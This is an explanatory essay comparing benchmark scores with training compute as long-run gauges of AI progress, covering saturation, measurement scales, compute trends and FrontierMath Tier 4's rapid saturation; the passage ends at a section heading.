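# Why forecasters distrusted benchmarks as long-run measures of AI progress, and whether compute did better

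## Benchmarks, training compute and what a long-run measure must do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both are gauges of AI progress. Although compute measures what a developer puts into a model and benchmarks measure the result, people who forecast AI over years or decades have often relied on compute, partly because operations are easy to count and partly because they had trouble with benchmark scores.

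### How a score comes about

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers so that the models can be ranked, much as a spelling test ranks a class. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2020, uses multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A program checks each of the model's answers against an answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the scale need not run from 0% to 100%. A model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a model that answers every question correctly below 100%.

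Scores also depend partly on luck, because a test has a finite number of questions. For n questions and a fractional score s, the standard error is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). A model that scores 90% on 400 questions has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so its score is not significantly different from a rival's 93% at the usual 95% confidence level. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied a more cautious version of the formula to 60 language benchmarks, replacing n with √n so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the comparison. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when evaluators can no longer reliably separate the top models and the scores approach the benchmark's practical ceiling.

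### What training compute counts

To train a model, a computer runs an example through a network, measures the error, adjusts the network's internal numbers, and repeats this with the next example. Nearly all of that work is addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the training run.

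Training compute adds up the way household electricity use does, a comparison OpenAI makes in a note quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. A two-kilowatt heater running for three hours uses six kilowatt-hours, and so does a one-kilowatt heater running for six. Likewise, a thousand chips working for a day perform the same number of FLOP as a hundred identical chips working for ten days. OpenAI measures these totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. FLOP is often confused with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second and measures the hardware's speed, as kilowatts measure a heater's power.

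### Inputs, outputs and impact

Compute measures input, as do the quantity of training data, the number of researchers and the money spent. Benchmark scores measure output. Productivity, revenue and employment measure impact. For the pupil with the spelling list, the input is hours of practice, the output is the mark, and the impact is any difference good spelling later makes to a career.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* names three drivers of AI progress (better algorithms, data and compute) and describes only compute as "unusually quantifiable". A later forum post, *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, similarly calls compute probably the easiest input to estimate. This ease of measurement is a reason to favour compute regardless of any faults in benchmarks.

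A forecaster who projects an input, such as training compute, must also estimate how much capability a given amount of it produces, a step that projecting benchmark scores avoids. Measures of AI's impact are closest to what most people want to know, but they lag behind capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the date when a capability first exists from the date when firms deploy it and the date when it shows up in the economy. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

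Sarma and colleagues also grade the signals that forecasters use for robustness, which covers how consistent and independent a signal is but not how well it predicts any particular date. Compute trends get a "high" and forecasts of economic impact a "low". Alongside the high grade, they warn that compute is "necessary but not sufficient" for capability.

### Why ten years is different

Long-range AI forecasting is a small field. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez compiled OpenAI's 2018 figures on compute. At Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built forecasting models around compute. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps databases of compute and benchmark results. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. This length is called the model's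 time horizon. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pools predictions from many forecasters, and organisers of forecasting contests have asked entrants to predict benchmark scores.

Many of the questions forecasters ask about AI concern events decades away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

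Someone choosing a model this month needs a benchmark only to rank a few current models correctly, and can switch to another if it stops working next year. A forecaster looking ten years ahead needs a single measure that applies to models from 2019, 2026 and 2036. The size of the measured differences between those models must also be meaningful, or the forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

MMLU ranked OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 correctly but is a poor measure of long-run progress. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues. A straight line through those scores passes 100%, the highest possible score, within about a year of the second. An S-shaped curve that flattens near the top avoids this problem, but it predicts a score close to 100% for every later year. That prediction is likely to be right but gives no information about further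 progress.

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), does not saturate as benchmarks do. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold per year since 2010. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply it by between one million and sixty million. Whether anyone could pay for this growth is a serious question, but FLOP would still work as a unit of measurement.

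### Three kinds of scale

Extending a line or quoting a growth rate also requires a certain kind of scale. The psychologist Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), and temperature illustrates it well.

Someone who dips a hand into three basins and ranks them as cool, warm and hot is using an ordinal scale. It records only order, so the labels 1, 2, 3 would do as well as 1, 2, 50. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 is the same size as the step from 70 to 80. Zero on that scale is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*). The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, on which "twice as hot" is meaningful. In kelvins the two objects are at about 333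 and 303, a difference of about 10%.

Stevens distinguished the types of scale by which changes to the numbers lose no information. A ratio scale allows multiplication by a constant, as when inches become centimetres. An interval scale also allows the addition of a constant. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. If an evaluator squared every score on a benchmark, 40% would become 16% and 80% would become 64%, but the ranking of models would stay the same. Nothing in the test results would show that the original spacing, rather than the new one, matched real differences in capability. A raw score is therefore an ordinal measure of capability. Stevens also classed intelligence scales as ordinal, but he wrote that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results even though it breaks the rules.

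Stevens treats counting as the most basic ratio scale. Training compute is a count of operations, so it is meaningful to say that compute doubled in six months. A benchmark score is also a count, and eighty right answers are exactly twice forty, but that doesn't mean capability has doubled. Compute's advantage is narrower than it looks because the number of FLOP measures the effort put into training on a ratio scale, not the resulting capability.

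### Five complaints, and five tests

Each of the standard complaints against benchmarks converts into a test that a forecaster can apply to any measure.

1. Saturation. The best models soon score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of their 60 benchmarks, and *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) had already described new language benchmarks filling up quickly. A full score can be good news, if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task, but it ends the trend line all the same. The test is whether the measure will still separate the leading models at the end of the forecast period.

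2. Contamination. Test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, and the score rises the way a pupil's does when the word list leaks the night before. Here the test is whether a developer can push the number up without improving the thing it stands for. Compute is not obviously immune: a developer can waste operations on a badly designed model, and Sarma and colleagues warn that rules with compute thresholds invite gaming and that the figures are often proprietary.

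3. No common scale. Evaluators can compare two models directly only if both took the same benchmark, and even then developers often report results from non-standard prompts that outsiders cannot match. A measure passes if values from different years and different models stand on one scale whose unit keeps its meaning. For compute the doubt concerns the unit. In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a 2020 study, a new translation system beat an older one with 61 times less training compute only three years later, so a FLOP bought far more at the end of that period than at the start.

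4. Floor and ceiling effects. A hard test gives every weak model the same zero and an easy test gives every strong model the same near-perfect mark. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Saturation sets in as models improve, whereas a floor can hide differences from the day a benchmark appears. The question for any measure is whether it registers real differences at both extremes. Compute separates a tiny training run from a huge one without trouble, but it gives the same value to a good model and a poor one if both took the same number of operations.

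5. Economic value. A model can do well on exam questions and still be of little use in an office. If the forecast concerns jobs or growth, the measure has to move when those things move, or at least before they do. Compute stands a step further from the economy than scores do, so it starts with no advantage on this test.

If benchmarks saturate because their questions leak, those with private questions should last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to assess saturation and contamination separately.

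### Forecasters who used scores anyway

Not all forecasters distrusted benchmarks, and one of the best-known successes in AI forecasting came from extrapolating a performance score. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the chess ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls this an exception in a generally poor record. Chess ratings do well on most of the five tests. Because they come from results against opponents, they have no fixed maximum, they put people and programs on one scale, and they are hard to inflate with fake wins. They do not meet the fifth test, and the forecast looked only two years ahead, using thirty years of data.

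Gruetzemacher and colleagues also surveyed specialists in forecasting and related fields, over two rounds. Fifteen of the 32 people they invited took part, and twelve rated the importance of research questions from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 4.10 to the question of which indicators are most useful (the candidates were compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance). The question of which performance metrics work best received 4.26, among the highest averages on the list. With so few raters, small differences between averages mean little, but these specialists clearly still saw value in scores. In 2025, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also relied on scores, combining results from 38 benchmarks and extrapolating them to October 2028.

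## OpenAI's 2018 count of training compute and the reasons for using it

Most later work on trends in training compute starts from *AI and Compute*, the 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI. They estimated the compute used to train 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. At the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have grown roughly sixfold over the same period.

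Amodei and Hernandez chose 15 systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to allow an estimate, so the set was not a representative sample of AI research as a whole. They listed separately some important results that had used little compute. One was the 2017 Transformer, the design behind most language models since, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. They estimated that Google's 2016 neural translation system took 79 petaflop/s-days, almost 900 times as much.

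### Two ways to count AlexNet

The first method works from the design of the network. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion add-multiplies to process one image, and each add-multiply is two operations. Working out how to adjust the network afterwards costs about twice as much as processing the image, so the total per image is three times the cost of processing alone. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training images 90 times:

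1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 470 petaFLOP, a petaFLOP being 10¹⁵ operations. (The rounded factors actually multiply to 486.)

The second method works from the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a theoretical top speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. Chips rarely run at top speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that these managed a third of it:

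2 × 1.58 trillion × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two estimates for AlexNet, 470 and 500 petaFLOP, are about 6% apart. The methods agreed less closely for a 2017 project that used a neural network to design other networks, giving 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. For Google's translation system, Amodei and Hernandez had to guess how much more training the commercial version had received than the research version. They guessed between ten and a hundred times as much and multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32.

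OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two to three. A benchmark score wrong by a factor of three would be useless, but compute was growing so fast that an error of that size hardly mattered. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, a threefold error moves a system about five months along a five-year trend.

### The shortcut for language models

Language models later made the first method much easier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token. The adjustment step again costs twice as much, which makes six operations in all:

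training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ÜberWeb* (2026) still treats this as the standard approximation. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, it gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three million times AlexNet's total.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also left it out, on the grounds that it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, *ÜberWeb* counts only the active parameters.

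Estimating compute takes more steps for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from graded attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute used to write the attempts, run a reference model over them and update the model. For each token of an attempt, the first two steps each take two operations per parameter and the third takes six, for a total of about ten. An outsider who knows a model's size and training data still cannot make this estimate without knowing how many attempts the model made.

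### A recount with more systems

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated OpenAI's count with 123 systems. They chose compute for much the same reason, calling it the "most readily quantified factor" in AI progress. Their doubling times were longer than OpenAI's, at 21.3 months before 2010 and 5.7 months for most systems from 2010 to 2022. They treated a small group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate trend with a doubling time of 9.9 months.

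Sevilla and colleagues reran their analysis on roughly OpenAI's period and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the two teams' counts broadly agreed. OpenAI's figure was much shorter than theirs either because growth slowed after 2017 or because the very large models of 2015 to 2017 started a new, higher trend, which made a single line fitted to all the models too steep. Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second explanation, though they had first picked out the very large models by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match.

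Researchers could count the operations in each system quite well and still disagree about the trend enough to greatly change a long-run forecast. Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 40 billion, while doubling every 9.9 months multiplies it by about 4,500.

### From compute to capability

OpenAI chose to measure training compute partly because it was easy to count. Amodei and Hernandez also wrote that the compute used to train a single model was the number "most likely to correlate" with how powerful the best models are. They offered little evidence for this beyond remarking that, in many areas, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance.

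In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts (revised February 2019), Ben Garfinkel drew the opposite lesson from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. The growth was also less sustainable, so progress might soon slow. Garfinkel pointed to drug research, where spending has risen exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady, and people see this as bad news.

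He saw a way around the objection, which was to estimate from the human brain how much compute a human-level system needs. Faster growth in compute would then imply an earlier date for human-level AI. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing. Ajeya Cotra attempted it in her 2020 forecast.

Kaplan and colleagues supplied what both sides had lacked, a measured return on compute. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. When developers divide the budget well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

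L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. The returns were poor, as Garfinkel had suspected, but regular, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Anyone already tracking compute now seemed to have the missing way to predict loss from it.

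The link between lower loss and useful ability was weaker than it looked. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to find out whether lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. Loss is also not a universal scale, because the constants in the equation depend on how the developer splits text into tokens.

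The law also has to fail eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general form, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses. The percentage cut then applies only to the loss above L∞. The book treats the law as a local, empirical fit.

Kaplan and colleagues' equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the law to break down by that point. GPT-3 used more than a third of that amount the same year. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model five times larger and double the data, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that the best amount of data grows about as fast as the model. Two runs with equal compute could therefore produce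 models of different quality, depending on which recommendation the developer followed.

### What forecasters said about benchmarks before 2022

*AI and Compute* does not criticize benchmarks. The record from 2018 shows only that its authors found compute easy to count and expected it to track capability. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez said the work had not shown whether compute mattered more than algorithms or data, only that compute deserved attention and was "very measurable".

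In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown explained in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* why a collection of benchmark records gives a poor picture of overall progress. Their explanation clearly includes two of the five standard complaints about benchmarks.

One problem with benchmarks is saturation. By their account, AI took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The other problem is the lack of a common scale. Researchers reported accuracy on one task, game ratings on another and translation scores on a third, and had no way to compare the tasks' difficulty.

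Hernandez and Brown also noticed that equal gains in score can represent more progress near a benchmark's ceiling. They considered going from 94.99% to 99.99% far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first cuts the error rate about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by slightly less than half. They did not raise the problem at the floor, where weak models all score zero. Kaplan and colleagues evidently had both ends in mind a few months earlier, when they praised language tasks for their "high ceiling and low floor", but they were explaining why their own measure worked.

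Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that the best argument for AI progress being slow was that researchers mostly measured it on problems that weren't the most important. This is close to the modern complaint that benchmarks don't measure economic value. But in their paper, Hernandez and Brown defended research measures as early signs of economic effects that might take decades to arrive.

Contamination is missing from their list. AI developers already knew about it. GPT-3's developers had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in. Sevilla and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but as an example of a mistake too expensive to correct by retraining. Forecasters seem to have started citing contamination as a reason to distrust scores only later.

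Hernandez and Brown's complaints were not an argument for replacing benchmarks with compute, since their own method relied on a benchmark. They wanted to measure how the compute needed to reach a fixed score, in this case AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, fell as algorithms improved. Hernandez also said in the interview that a model of AI progress based only on compute, or only on algorithms, was "kind of doomed".

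Forecasters counted compute first, because they could. Two years later, one of the same people raised some of the objections to benchmarks, in support of a different measure. The familiar account, in which forecasters turned to compute because they saw what was wrong with benchmarks, therefore gets the order wrong.

### The case for monitoring capabilities

Others wanted more measurement of capabilities. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments test AI systems already in use and follow benchmark results in fields that matter for policy. They argued that officials who had followed computer vision scores could have anticipated commercial facial recognition and looked into its biases sooner, a warning that a count of operations could not have given.

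Whittlestone and Clark knew that a single test could mislead. They suggested comparing results on ImageNet with results on two harder versions, one of photographs that models tend to get wrong and another of cartoons, sculptures and the like. If scores rose on the original but not on the variants, the systems were improving without becoming more reliable. They also suggested that governments could fund tests in areas that had no good ones, such as robotics.

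Whittlestone and Clark kept compute as a supplementary measure, noting that inputs may sometimes give an earlier warning than performance. Clark had co-written the 2019 addendum to *AI and Compute*, which extended the count back to 1959. The disagreement was partly about time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to answer, among other things, which applications might be possible in two to five years, and a benchmark may well stay useful that long. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that developers report both their systems' capabilities and their hardware stockpiles, and warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

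### How long the growth could last

Training compute has no maximum value, but budgets limit how long it can keep growing at the same rate. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, estimated the cost of continuing the 3.4-month doubling trend at Google's cloud rates of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would have cost about $1.65 million. A training run that kept to the trend would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at more than $450 million, and would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, that would be delayed only until May 2027.

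Lohn and Musser also expected trouble with the supply of chips and with coordinating thousands of them. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and might have broken already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date.

They were right about the 3.4-month doubling, but growth has remained very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

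| Count | Period and systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959–2012 | about 2 years | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018, largest runs | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022, without the very large models | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022, very large models | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
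| Epoch AI | since 2020, frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly six million petaflop/s-days. If OpenAI's original trend had continued, a training run would have reached that size before the end of 2022. Larger runs may well have taken place since Grok 4, but developers of closed models have mostly stopped publishing the details needed to estimate compute, and Epoch AI marks some of its own estimates "Speculative".

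Two sources of growth in training compute may soon weaken. The first is longer training runs, which account for about a third of the increase since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that developers should reach around 2027. The second is the supply of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Leading companies have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI notes that once that share is large, their growth will depend much more on the pace of global chip production.

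## FrontierMath Tier 4 and how fast hard tests saturate

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, saying on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

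### How mathematicians made the problems

Epoch AI published the first three tiers of FrontierMath in November 2024, because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. It worked with more than 60 mathematicians on 300 unpublished problems, ranging from hard undergraduate questions to early doctoral research questions. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Fields medalist Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain beyond AI for several years. Models that reason at length before answering soon began to do well, and Epoch AI added a fourth tier.

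Most Tier 4 authors were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent a few weeks on a small piece of research in their own field and condensed the result into one question whose answer a program could check. Epoch AI also invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium, where they reworked their problems to defeat the strategies AI models were using at the time. Judges gave awards based partly on how long they guessed each problem would remain unsolved by AI.

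Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, described writing a problem for Tier 4 in an interview with Research in Poland (2025). The answer had to be a very large number so that no model could guess it by chance, and his written solution runs to 13 dense pages. The group tested its problems on advanced models and discarded many of the drafts. Naskręcki doubted that any mathematician could solve all 50 problems.

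According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model could reason and run Python code before submitting a short program that returned its answer. Each answer earned one point or none. Epoch AI published two of the problems as samples and scored models on the other 48, so each problem was worth about two percentage points.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

QbitAI puts the starting point at about 5%, while Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of 48 problems. Most other leading models scored zero.

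Progress on Tier 4 was slow at first and hard to measure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead too small to be statistically significant. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time, though the two sets of problems differed. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%, even though Epoch AI had to mark three of its answers wrong because of connection errors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro doubled that score to 38%.

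| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% |

The jump in the middle of the table is partly due to corrections to the test. OpenAI had found more mistakes in FrontierMath than it expected, so Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. The audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If correct solutions to all 19 had been marked wrong, the highest possible score on the original test would have been about 62%. The actual maximum was probably higher, but nobody can tell how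 much of the rise from 38% to 83% came from better models rather than the corrections.

Epoch AI had already changed the test conditions once, in November 2025, when it raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out. It reran some recent models under the new limit, which helped, but scores from July 2025 and 2026 still aren't fully comparable.

The revised set has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% matches 40 of the other 41. Epoch AI counted a problem as solved if any model had ever solved it, and judged the set saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last one left. OpenAI also wrote on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" Tier 4.

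Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise in scores, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the 20 problems OpenAI could not see and 25% on the 28 it could. With so few problems, that difference was not statistically significant.

### A test that has not filled up

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions from many academic disciplines, have risen nearly as fast but have not reached 100%. Its creators, Phan and colleagues, reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools such as web search, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gain of 66 points in 22 months is still very large. A straight line through the two scores would pass 100% in the summer of 2027.

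For now, Humanity's Last Exam still tells strong models apart, and it doesn't always rank them as Tier 4 does. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch by the company noze, points out that in OpenAI's own tables the model with the near-perfect Tier 4 score came last on the exam. A forecaster who had followed only one of the two tests would have seen the model as either near the maximum score or behind the others, depending on the test.

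### How common saturation is

Ott and colleagues' 2022 survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large share of them quickly approached saturation. Many others never came into wide use, and when few developers report scores on a benchmark, forecasters have no trend to extend. Progress on particular tasks also tended to come in unforeseen bursts, which makes extrapolation difficult because a quiet stretch before a burst looks just like a lasting slowdown.

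Akhtar and colleagues gave each of their 60 language benchmarks a saturation score. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically tied and score near the ceiling. They call it stagnant if the top models are tied well below the ceiling, since a new kind of model may pull ahead and make the test useful again.

Their index compares the first-placed model, with score s₁, to the fifth, with score s₅. For a test with n questions:

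SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models, and R is that gap divided by SE. When the leading models have similar scores, R is near zero and S is near 1, and S falls towards zero as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

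Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the top model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The formula uses √n, so the 10,000 questions count as only 100. The standard error is √(0.1126/100), or about 3.4 percentage points, which makes the two-point gap about 0.6 standard errors. Squaring that gives an R² of about 0.36 and an S of about 0.70, so the test only just counts as highly saturated.

Without the square root, all 10,000 questions would count in full, the same two-point gap would be six standard errors wide, and S would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the square root, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories. Most moved to a neighbouring one. The finding that some tests are much more saturated than others therefore holds with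 or without the square root, but the headline count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60, 14 of them very highly, depends on a judgement call about whether to use it.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, because the formula doesn't account for whether the scores are high. Five models tied at 30% could produce the same S as five tied at 95%. Some of the 29 may therefore be cases of stagnation rather than saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

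### What makes a test last

Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is modest and not statistically significant by itself, though age remained one of the best predictors when Akhtar and colleagues controlled for the other features in a regression. The figure for newer benchmarks is more worrying for a ten-year forecast, because those tests had stopped separating the leading models within two years of release.

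Larger tests were less saturated, as expected, since more questions can detect smaller differences. But some of this result is built into the method, because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. If two tests have identical scores, the longer one gets the lower index.

Several popular remedies for saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Private test sets did no better than public ones, though there were only four private ones. Tier 4 was also mostly private and saturated quickly, although its funder could see more than half the problems.

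Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. That advantage can be small in practice, since Tier 4 lasted 14 months even though some of the best-qualified authors available wrote it.

Whether Tier 4 is saturated also depends on the definition. Akhtar and colleagues' measure, S, uses the square root of the number of problems as the test's effective size, which is 6.4 for Tier 4's 41 private problems. If the leader scores 97.6% and the fifth model scores, say, 83.0%, S is about 0.44, which they would call moderate, so the test might still separate the current leaders. Epoch AI asked instead whether any problems remained that no model had solved. This is closer to a forecaster's concern, because the next model can gain only one more problem, however much better it is.

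### What happens to the trend line

When models can solve nearly all of a test, its makers usually write a harder one. On September 1, 2026, shortly before a model solved the last Tier 4 problem, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

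In the same month, one model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath's Erdős problems. Both results are informative, but a forecaster can't plot them on one graph, because the scores don't show whether going from 3% to 10% on the Erdős problems would be a bigger advance than going from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 was.

Statisticians can sometimes link an old test to a new one through models that took both, but those models need middling scores on both. Makers of new tests tend to rule this out from the start by making them too hard for current models. Tier 4's makers strengthened their problems until current models failed them, so the low scores at launch were largely a result of how they chose the problems. With four of five models at zero on the newest test, forecasters have very little data for linking it to older ones.

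Developers make the gap worse by changing which tests they report. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a study of three model families, found that the benchmarks differed between families and even between successive versions within one family, partly because older tests had saturated. Companies have good reason to drop a saturated test, but old and new models then can't be compared on either that test or its replacement unless somebody pays to run the missing evaluations.

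### In defence of full tests

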